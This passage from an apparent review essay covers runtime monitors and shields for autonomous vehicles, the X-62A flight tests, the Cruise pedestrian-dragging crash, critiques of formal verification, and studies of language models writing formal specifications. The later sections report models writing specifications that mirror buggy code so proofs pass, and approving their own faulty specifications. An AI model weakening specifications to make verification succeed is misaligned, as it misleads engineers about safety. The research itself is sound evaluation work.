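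Some monitors don't use the proposed command in their check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the largest possible change in the vehicle's state in one time step. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², such a monitor hands over control below 42.8 m regardless of the network's command. This rule is simpler, but it sometimes interrupts a harmless command.

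Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If they return it as soon as that controller's commands are safe again, control can switch back and forth several times a second, which wears out the machinery and unsettles passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

### Shields

A shield corrects a single unsafe action instead of handing the vehicle to another controller. In the last row of the table, Simplex brakes at 5 m/s² when the request is to speed up. A shield would use the safe command closest to the request, here an acceleration of about 1.2 m/s².

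That correction is of little use, because it uses up nearly all the spare room and the car must brake hard in the next cycle. Designers can make the shield act earlier by limiting how fast the spare room may shrink. For example, if the spare room is h metres, the limit could be h metres per second. At 20 m/s, this limit begins to matter when h falls to 20, at a gap of 60 m. At a gap of 50 m, the car must already brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. The ride is smoother than with a switch at 42 m, but the shield interferes sooner.

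If a machine has a fixed set of actions, a shield can be a table of the permitted ones, like the speed limits from the braking game. Developers also use shields in training. A network that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions, and a penalty for crashing discourages them but doesn't prevent them. Hobbs and colleagues note that filtering the actions can keep the machine safe while it learns, although researchers haven't settled how best to include a filter in training.

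### What the X-62A flights showed

The best-known example of fast-changing AI behind a fixed guard is the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme from DARPA, which also ran HACMS. ACE used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In less than a year, the team went from installing machine-learning agents to flying them in mock dogfights against a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024).

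The system that protected the aircraft was much older than the AI. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school upgraded the computers in 2022 but did not change the trips. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

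ACE is good evidence for the claim about speed, since the team rewrote the agents repeatedly without rebuilding what protected the aircraft. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were safe. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but the agents may still have run into the limits and caused automatic trips, which this report doesn't count. Even 21 flawless flights with unchanged software would show only that fewer than about one flight in seven goes wrong. The final backup was also a person on board, which an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have.

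The tests were also narrow. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things missing from the X-62A tests. The Air Force has since addressed the first of these gaps with a campaign in which an AI agent used live infrared sensor data to make 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* (2026). A parallel campaign evaluated new constraints meant to keep AI agents within limits set by the operator, but the published account gives no figures for how well they worked. Safety pilots were still aboard when Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion AI on the aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

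More detailed results come from a safety filter called Guardrails, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that it blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. When that margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1.

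A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits. In an altitude test, the pilot tried to push through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. It also stayed inside its geofence each time. However, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the model simplifies how the real actuators behave. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act earlier than necessary near the floor.

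Singletary heads a company that sells this kind of technology, but the paper reports these shortcomings openly. Its evidence about the guard is better than ACE's because someone tried to defeat the guard. However, no AI agent flew the aircraft in these tests, so they don't show how well the guard handles an agent whose mistakes are stranger than a person's.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

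In October 2026 Zheng and colleagues proposed a larger design around the same kind of guard. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack is for vehicles that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. These models may help drive the vehicle and may help engineers write its specifications, tests and monitors. The design treats their output in both roles only as a proposal. Independent tools check the engineering work wherever correctness has a formal definition, and a Simplex layer enforces the resulting limits while the vehicle runs.

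For a drone that must choose where to land, a language model reads the regulations and accident reports and proposes a rule, such as "never descend within 10 m of a person". A parser checks the rule's form, and a solver checks that it doesn't contradict the other rules. If a check fails, the language model gets the counterexample and tries again. Engineers then turn the rule into a monitor and use another tool to check that the monitor matches the rule. Simulated landings show when the drone's vision becomes unreliable.

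In flight, the vision model converts images into a list of objects, with their positions and the uncertainty about each. The monitor works from this list. If a proposed movement would break the rule, a shield changes the movement. If the uncertainty grows too large, a verified controller takes over and makes the drone hover or abandon the landing.

The stack could also save work after updates. If a new vision model meets the same contract as the old one, engineers need not verify the whole drone again. But someone has to show that the new model meets it, and a contract such as "detects every person within 30 m" is a claim about the world that tests can support only statistically. Zheng and colleagues present the stack as a research agenda, with no experiment on the complete system. Its separate parts are realistic, since several existing systems use a language model to make proposals and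 a conventional tool to check them. But it is not yet known whether guarantees about the parts add up to one about the vehicle, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the guard can fail

The monitor usually relies on the same sensors as the controller it guards. Suppose the braking car's sensor overstates the gap by 3 m. The safe controller then starts braking 37 to 39 m from the obstacle, but the car needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 3 to 5.5 m/s. As with a synthesised controller, extra margin compensates for a limited error like this one, but not for a camera that misses the obstacle.

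The published replies deal mainly with sensors that fail in a recognisable way. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second but slows to 10, which software can easily detect. They acknowledge that data that arrives on time but is wrong is often harder to catch, though a description of what the data should look like may help. Detecting the fault doesn't restore the protection. Auto GCAS must not act when a system it depends on has failed, because it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An alert pilot can manage without it for a while, but an unverified AI agent would then be flying with no guard. A separate sensor for the monitor would help more, provided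 the same fog or glare doesn't affect both.

Shared software creates a similar problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a crash in the operating system can disable the monitor and the safe controller together, and proposes restarting the computer to recover. The partitions that HACMS used are another defence.

Not every vehicle has a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aeroplane has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane can circle in a safe area and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. However, the aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, and only if the airspace stays clear. Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft heading for both the ground and a geofence may have to cross the geofence to avoid the ground. One modular design deals with the most urgent danger first and accepts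 that the aircraft may break the other limit.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks a backup controller's plans during operation, for cases where engineers can't verify the controller in advance. In such designs, a command goes through only if the vehicle will still have a complete plan that ends in a safe state. If the backup then fails to find a new plan, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In simulation, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The runtime checks remove the need to prove the backup correct, but the aircraft must start with a safe plan and the model of its flight must be accurate.

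Thresholds are a weak point because many of them come from tests. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Zheng and colleagues accept that such thresholds are "not formal guarantees". They respond by proving the monitor's logic, setting its numbers by testing, and keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that engineers need to verify the guard only once. For example, if the safe controller takes over whenever a vision network's confidence drops below 80%, that threshold may be wrong for the next version of the network. The monitor's model can also be wrong, as when rain weakens the brakes, unless engineers assume the worst case or the monitor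 checks the model against the vehicle's actual behaviour.

A cautious monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly intervenes in one of every million checks and runs ten checks a second, it will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, that is about 36 times an hour, and hard braking can itself cause a crash. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions".

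Several designs try to make interventions milder or less frequent. Auto GCAS has a second mode for low flying, with smaller safety margins and therefore less protection. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' commands to avoid sudden handovers, much as Guardrails does. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes architectures that replace the single backup with several layers, because a guarantee based on one restrictive safe region makes the vehicle too cautious. These methods don't help the monitor distinguish a plastic bag from a child, and setting its threshold to ignore more bags will also make it miss more children.

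## The case that automation cannot replace engineering judgement

A person has to decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision, because a monitor cannot determine this. Sceptics of automation think that decisions like this make up most of safety engineering. They generally accept the mathematics behind synthesis, proof and testing, but they object that every tool starts from a specification and a model, and that many accidents begin with mistakes people made in writing them.

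### Accidents in which no part failed

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the engines. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent could also set off the sensors. Engineers knew this, but it wasn't in the software's requirements. The software most likely registered the jolt as a landing and cut the engines about 40 m above the ground.

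The legs worked as designed and the software met its requirements, so an attempt to prove that it met them would have succeeded. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable parts don't guarantee it. Analysts using her method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), therefore start from the harm and work out how each command could cause it. A command can cause harm if it is missing, dangerous in the circumstances, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

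For the braking car, the proof rules out a missing or late command, which would mean hitting the obstacle. But braking can also be dangerous, for example when a lorry is close behind. The proof doesn't account for the lorry, so a car that satisfies it could still cause a crash.

Leveson's examples show that flawed requirements can destroy a spacecraft, but she chose them to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. A simulation of the whole lander might also have exposed the fault, but only if somebody had included the jolt in it.

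### The Cruise collision

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants driverless-car companies to argue that their cars are safe rather than present a list of passed tests. He was the main author of UL 4600, a 2020 American standard that requires a safety case. In a safety case, the company has to explain why its tests were the right ones, which a list of passed tests doesn't do, and an independent reviewer can challenge the explanation. The standard also requires companies to keep measuring after launch whether their claims still hold.

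Cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had driven over five million miles before their first pedestrian injury. By the 3/n rule, that record supports only an injury rate below about one per 1.7 million miles. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

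The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the findings (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the findings into a single timeline.

| Seconds from impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The software soon predicts that she will clear its lane, and the car keeps accelerating | 5.5 mph |
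| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, but the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, 20 feet further on | 0 |

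The software had tracked the woman steadily until the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter its own car's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, and it braked because it treats any unidentified object in its path as a possible pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs the whole time she was being dragged, but the software never identified them.

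According to Exponent, better identification alone would not have prevented the dragging, because the software responds to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian. The problem was the software's wrong estimate of her position, which led it to classify the collision as a side impact. Its programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of accident Leveson describes.

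Several automated checks could have caught parts of this sequence, each against a different specification.

California law requires drivers to take due care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk and to slow down or take other action as necessary. A program that searched driving logs for cars accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk would have flagged this car's approach. But someone would first have had to decide how strictly to translate "as necessary" into code.

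For the first impact, the specification is simply "hit nobody", but the simulator must allow other road users to hit each other and throw a body into the next lane. Cruise staff called this scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened. If a search had found it beforehand, they might well have dismissed it as absurd. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, considers the scenario quite foreseeable.

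The software took 0.53 seconds to order braking after the woman landed in the lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 6.55 m requires a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², not counting any delay in the brakes. Exponent calculated that the car could have narrowly avoided her if the software had ordered braking immediately. Timing tests could enforce a limit on this delay, although a car that reacts faster may also brake unnecessarily more often.

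**The dragging.** The most useful rule would have been that after any contact the car doesn't drive off until a person clears it to move. In temporal logic, with ¬ for "not", this is

G(contact → (¬drive U cleared)).

A model checker would have found that Cruise's design breaks this rule, because the design included pulling over after a side impact. A runtime monitor could also have enforced the rule without recognising a pedestrian or identifying which side of the car had hit her. But if the specification had been "after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, make an emergency stop", and the software in the model always classified collisions correctly, the same model checker could have proved the design safe.

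Koopman suggests that Cruise may have written the pull-over rule in response to pressure from the city, which had complained for months about stopped robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews. He recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Cruise later changed the software and recalled 950 cars.

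The accident supports the sceptics' claim that a tool is only as good as its specification. But it also counts against unaided judgement, since engineers had judged that moving after a side impact was acceptable. Koopman concludes that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. Automation can help with that method because a machine can check the rule about contact in millions of situations, but somebody has to write the rule first, which is much easier after the crash.

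### Can a proof reach the machine?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, taught it and used it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program. They saw little reason for anyone to believe the result if a verifier took 300 lines of code and, hours later, produced a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

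Claude's proofs about software libraries are far longer than that, but people can rely on them without reading them because a kernel has checked them. Compiler testing also provides direct evidence that unread proofs work. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time trying to make the proved parts of CompCert, a verified compiler, generate wrong code. They found no wrong-code errors in those parts, but found such errors in every other compiler they tested. The argument from 1979 still applies to specifications, which people have to read and dispute.

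James Fetzer's objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) is harder to answer. A theorem is about an abstract program, while a running program is a physical process in a chip. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". For example, repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so a program proved correct can still produce a wrong answer. Engineers can add this effect to their model of the hardware only after someone has discovered it.

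Andrew Dickson applied this argument to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He criticised the programme of Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Omohundro also answered him at length. Dickson's case has five premises.

**Proofs are about symbols, not the world.** Engineers verified software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars safely in 2021. But Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of Mars mission risk to software, and the proof did not cover the rest. Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still true, for example if it specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She adds that a limit on a probability also counts as a guarantee.

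One commenter on Ammann's reply called the claim that such models can be both true and useful "risible", and asked why anyone with a guarantee would plan for monitoring. Monitoring makes sense because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can check the model. The doubt about usefulness is more serious. Suppose a cautious model lets a person land 2 m in front of the car at any moment. To be sure of stopping in time, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² could never exceed √(2 × 5 × 2), about 4.5 m/s or 10 mph, even with instant reactions. A model that ruled out such events would have allowed normal speeds but been wrong in San Francisco. AI progress since 2024 hasn't removed this trade-off between truth and usefulness.

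**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro answers that a committee could approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing else. The proof would then concern software and hardware instead of biology, much as the rule about contact avoids the need to recognise a pedestrian.

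Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, where averages can't stand in for individual behaviour. Driving through a city is surely such a problem, and better theorem provers don't help with it, yet she lists autonomous vehicles among the promising near-term uses.

**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** Dickson points out that mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The reply is again that limits on the measurement error are enough, which is true for a car's speed. But the premise also holds for cameras in traffic, because the Cruise software had the wrong position for a woman it had just hit, and no limit on ordinary sensor error covers that mistake.

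Dickson argued that AI would help too late. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems, but he thought modelling and specification were harder, and expected major help with them only from superintelligence, if at all. Of his premises, this one has held up least well. When Ammann replied, the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI agents have since proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and verified Signal's library, for which one of them drafted the specifications under human guidance. But these successes are in mathematics and software, whose rules people can write down exactly. None of them produced a model of traffic with a proven limit on its error.

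**A buyer can check a proof but can't easily check that it describes the device being sold.** Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Proofs about compiled code have reduced this problem for software, but somebody still has to inspect the car for worn brakes or a misaligned camera.

### Is autonomy a break with established engineering?

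In *Autonomics* (2020), the computer scientists David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis called for a new engineering foundation for autonomous systems. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) develops the argument. An autonomous system must perceive its surroundings, build a model of them, choose among goals, plan, and update its own knowledge, while a thermostat or a lift does none of these. Sifakis and Harel argue that the established method of engineering from models can't handle that complexity, and that systems trained end to end can't explain their decisions. They recommend combining the two approaches.

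Sifakis and Harel also conclude that only simulation and testing can realistically assess a whole autonomous system. This supports the case for testing less than it seems to, because existing test theory uses a model of the system to define when testers have covered enough, and they think that autonomous systems need much stronger models and new criteria for success.

Autonomous systems may differ less sharply from conventional ones than some suggest. Farrell and colleagues note that many of the problems with autonomous systems also affect conventional ones, though autonomy makes them more pressing. The Mars Polar Lander supports this view, since its fault lay in a simple rule for switching off an engine.

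Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, restates the case after three more years of AI progress. He writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components alone can't currently guarantee. Showing such a rate by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours. Waymo had three serious crashes in that time, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 30 times Sifakis's figure. However, the human rate in Waymo's comparison works out at about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If "failure" means a serious crash, Sifakis is asking for a car some 500 times safer than a human driver, and a regulator could reasonably accept less.

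Sifakis also argues that good behaviour isn't enough, because trust depends on how a system uses its knowledge to decide. The Cruise car, for example, rightly braked for an object it hadn't identified, but it had lost track of the woman's position, and seconds later that gap led it to drag her. Inspecting the software's knowledge might have revealed the danger earlier, but a simple rule to stay stopped would have protected her even if that knowledge hadn't improved.

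### Which claims evidence can settle

Investigators could test Leveson's claim by recording, for every serious driverless-car crash and recall, whether each part had met its specification. If most cases were coding errors, better proofs and tests would prevent most of them, but if most resembled the Cruise collision, the effort should go into requirements. Investigators could also test Koopman's position by checking whether the company's safety case contained a claim that the incident proved false. If it didn't, the safety case had also failed to cover the danger.

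Fetzer's argument rests on a point of logic, so no experiment can refute it, but engineers can measure how often verified systems fail for reasons outside their models. Dickson's doubts about modelling would be much weaker if a car drove in ordinary traffic for years, at useful speeds, and its monitors never detected a breach of the written limits it operated under. Testing Sifakis's failure rate requires only enough hours of driving. His claim about knowledge can't be tested until somebody defines a measurement that can distinguish between two cars with identical behaviour.

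## Can the specification be written automatically?

Software can now write an autonomous system's code, tests and proofs, but an error in the specification carries over into all of them. The controller then does the wrong thing even though the tests pass and the proof is valid. Language models can also write specifications, so people may be able to hand over this job. Dickson argued in 2024 that specification would be harder to automate than proof. A good reason to expect this is that a proof assistant's kernel can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it, whereas no program can check a specification by looking up what people want. Optimists can reply that people write down much of what they want in English, which language models read well.

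### Specifications that prove too little

The braking car should have stopped by the time it reaches the obstacle. Suppose a language model instead writes that the car must never hit the obstacle while accelerating. This specification is too weak, because a verifier could prove a controller correct even if it lets the car coast into the obstacle at a steady 20 m/s. The verifier could also prove the controller with the mistyped threshold of 40 m correct, although that car can hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s with its brakes on.

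A specification can also be vacuous, which means that every controller satisfies it. Most specifications have the form "if these assumptions hold, the car stops in time". Suppose the model writes a specification for both dry and wet roads that assumes the braking rate is at least 5 m/s² and at most 4 m/s². No number meets both conditions, so the assumptions never hold, and even a controller that accelerates into the obstacle satisfies the specification.

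Assumptions that are possible but too narrow are harder to spot. If the specification assumes that the car starts an even number of metres away, the mistyped controller always begins braking at exactly 40 m and the proof succeeds. That assumption excludes a start from 101 m, the case that exposed the error.

Engineers can catch many of these faults automatically. A vacuity check uses a solver to look for one situation that meets all the assumptions, and here the solver would find that no braking rate does. A mutation test damages a working controller and checks that the specification now rejects it. If an engineer changes 42 to 40, the weak specification and the one that assumes an even starting distance both still accept the controller. An example-based test uses outcomes that a person has judged. Stopping 2 m short should pass, and hitting the obstacle at 3 m/s should fail even if the car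 is braking, but the weak specification accepts both.

Example-based tests don't need a controller, so engineers can run them before anyone writes code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a method that alters the output of a correct example and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. The method exposed a fault in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for the task of finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, without repeats, so it accepted an empty result even when the lists shared elements.

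### How well models write specifications

Nearly all the measurements come from short programming problems, where researchers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each problem, an agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 to write two conditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One condition defines the valid inputs and the other defines the correct outputs. The team then ran both conditions on hidden test cases, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A specification had to classify every case correctly.

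Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Some faulty specifications left out a condition on the inputs, while others accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the team had tested only whether specifications accept what they should. The team also looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. It had solved 153 of them in Python, so it wasn't simply failing to understand the problems.

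A faulty specification does more harm when the same model goes on to write the code. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested this with VeriCodeBench, a set of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model turned an English requirement into a specification, then wrote a program and tried to verify it against that specification. A solver checked each specification against a hidden list of everything it should contain. Across four models, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% verified against a complete specification. Nearly four in ten verified programs were therefore proved to meet only part of the requirement. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the solver gives no credit for specifications it can't parse.

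Repairing the code after a failed proof added few verified programs with complete specifications. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote C, repairs raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. More thorough specifications could also make verification harder. When Kimi-K2.7-Code had to list individual requirements before formalising them, its Rust specifications covered more, but the number of programs it verified fell from 91 to 60. A development loop that stops as soon as a proof succeeds will therefore tend to favour weak specifications. When the researchers supplied good specifications, Claude Sonnet 5 with the repair step verified every program in Java, Rust and Python, and 91% of those in C. For programs of this size, writing the specification now seems harder than writing the proof.

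Models can also copy a program's mistake into its specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models English requirements together with 903 incorrect C programs, without mentioning that the programs were incorrect. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of them. The proof still failed with most of the other specifications, but 33 incorrect programs passed with GPT-5.5's. In 27 of those cases, the specification described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior. Similarly, a model that had seen the 40 m threshold might add the assumption about even distances to make the proof succeed.

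GPT-5.5's specifications also let 126 of 500 correct programs pass, so about one in five of the programs that passed was wrong. That share would be lower in a normal project, because nearly two-thirds of the programs in this test were wrong. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered their scores.

The most encouraging result comes from *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026). Its system, LeetProof, has a language model write a specification in Lean with about ten examples. A model reviews the draft, and a random search then looks for wrong outputs that the specification accepts. The researchers report that 97.4% of the specifications for 188 short problems matched the intent. An AI prover showed that 150 were logically equivalent to specifications written by people. The researchers inspected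 the other 38 and found fault with five, two of which were just stricter than necessary. In 16 cases they blamed the human-written specification instead. By their count, the human-written specifications contained more mistakes than LeetProof's, but the researchers were grading their own system.

The random search caught only two of the seven faulty specifications that had passed the model's review. Three that were actually wrong got through because they were too strict only in unusual cases, and none of the model's examples covered those cases. Testing can't detect such a fault if the model that misunderstood the problem also chooses the examples. The search also assumes that each input has exactly one right output. That is reasonable for sorting a list, but a car can safely start braking at 50 m or at 42 m.

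Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, had older models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) write specifications for 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that rearrange data in memory. When the models worked from plain English, 83% of their 909 specifications kept the intended behaviour or required more, and 114 were too weak. When they started from a formal description, only 2 of 1,818 were too weak. Overall, only 31.4% of the functions verified. The researchers attributed 94% of the errors in a sample of failures to the models' poor knowledge of this type of verifier.

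### Why the results range from 21.5% to 97.4%

| Study | Task | How researchers judged a specification | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Short problems | Proof that it matched a human-written one, or their own reading | 97.4% |
| Fan and colleagues | C functions described in English | Reading by at least two researchers | 83% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contest problems | Right verdict on every hidden test | 21.5–77.8% |
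| Qian and colleagues | Functions in four languages | Full coverage of a hidden list, and code that verifies | 44.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Contest problems with incorrect code | Up to 40 tests each | About 25% |

Much of the difference between the studies comes from what each counted as success. Qian and colleagues required a working program as well as a good specification. Fan and colleagues counted a stricter specification as a success, but Agarwal and colleagues would have failed it if it rejected a single correct output. Contest problems are also harder than most of the others, and incorrect code can mislead a model.

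A low score may also reflect a weak prover. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a specification as passing only if Gemini 3 Pro could prove that it accepted every correct example. Gemini's own specifications passed for 28% of 164 problems. Specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed for only 30%, so the 28% is weak evidence of how well Gemini writes specifications.

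High scores can also mislead. Fan and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about specifications written from English because the English was ambiguous. Using a model as the judge is no safer. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to review 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

Strong models usually seem to formalise a short, clear requirement correctly, and newer ones will probably do better. But a proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong, and the same model misses many of these errors when it checks the specification again.

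### Helping people check specifications

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating what a user wants into checkable specifications. They can range from a few examples to a complete mathematical description, depending on how reliable the program has to be. He considers validating the specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether they are right.

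One of his group's tools, TiCoder, is designed to ask the user only useful questions. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for an input for which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, it may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

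For the braking car, such a tool might prompt the user to judge whether stopping 20 cm from the obstacle is acceptable. The answer could reveal that people want a metre of clearance, which the original specification left out. But the question comes up only if the candidate specifications differ on clearance, so the user won't see it if they all leave clearance out. In Cruise's case, the issue would have come up only if at least one candidate required the car to stay still after a side impact.

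Another approach is to translate the specification back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model describes what a specification guarantees without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification described removing the last. The test set includes 182 faulty specifications for the verifier Dafny, each with code that passes verification.

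The two-step method scored between 88% and 93%, where the score is the average of the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. It beat asking one model to compare the request and the specification directly by 8 to 10 points. Its improvement over a single model with a good checklist came mostly from fewer false alarms. On theorem statements in Lean, the two-step method caught 88% of the faults, while the single model with the checklist caught 96%. For a safety-critical system, the missed faults could matter more than the reduction in false alarms.

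In ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the software company HASH leads the work on how people and AI agents can write and audit specifications together. Auditing a vehicle's specification will be harder than the task TiCoder's users had, because they could judge an answer by looking at two short lists.

### From English to requirements for vehicles

Aerospace engineers already use a more cautious method, in which a person writes each requirement in restricted English and ordinary software translates it. NASA's Ames Research Center developed a tool for this called FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), according to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025). The engineer states when the requirement applies, which component it concerns, what the component must do and how soon. For the braking car, this might be "in driving mode, if gap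 < 42, the controller shall immediately satisfy braking". In temporal logic, that is roughly

G((driving ∧ gap < 42) → braking).

The word "immediately" matters because a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m during a one-second delay. A requirement written in ordinary English could easily leave out the timing.

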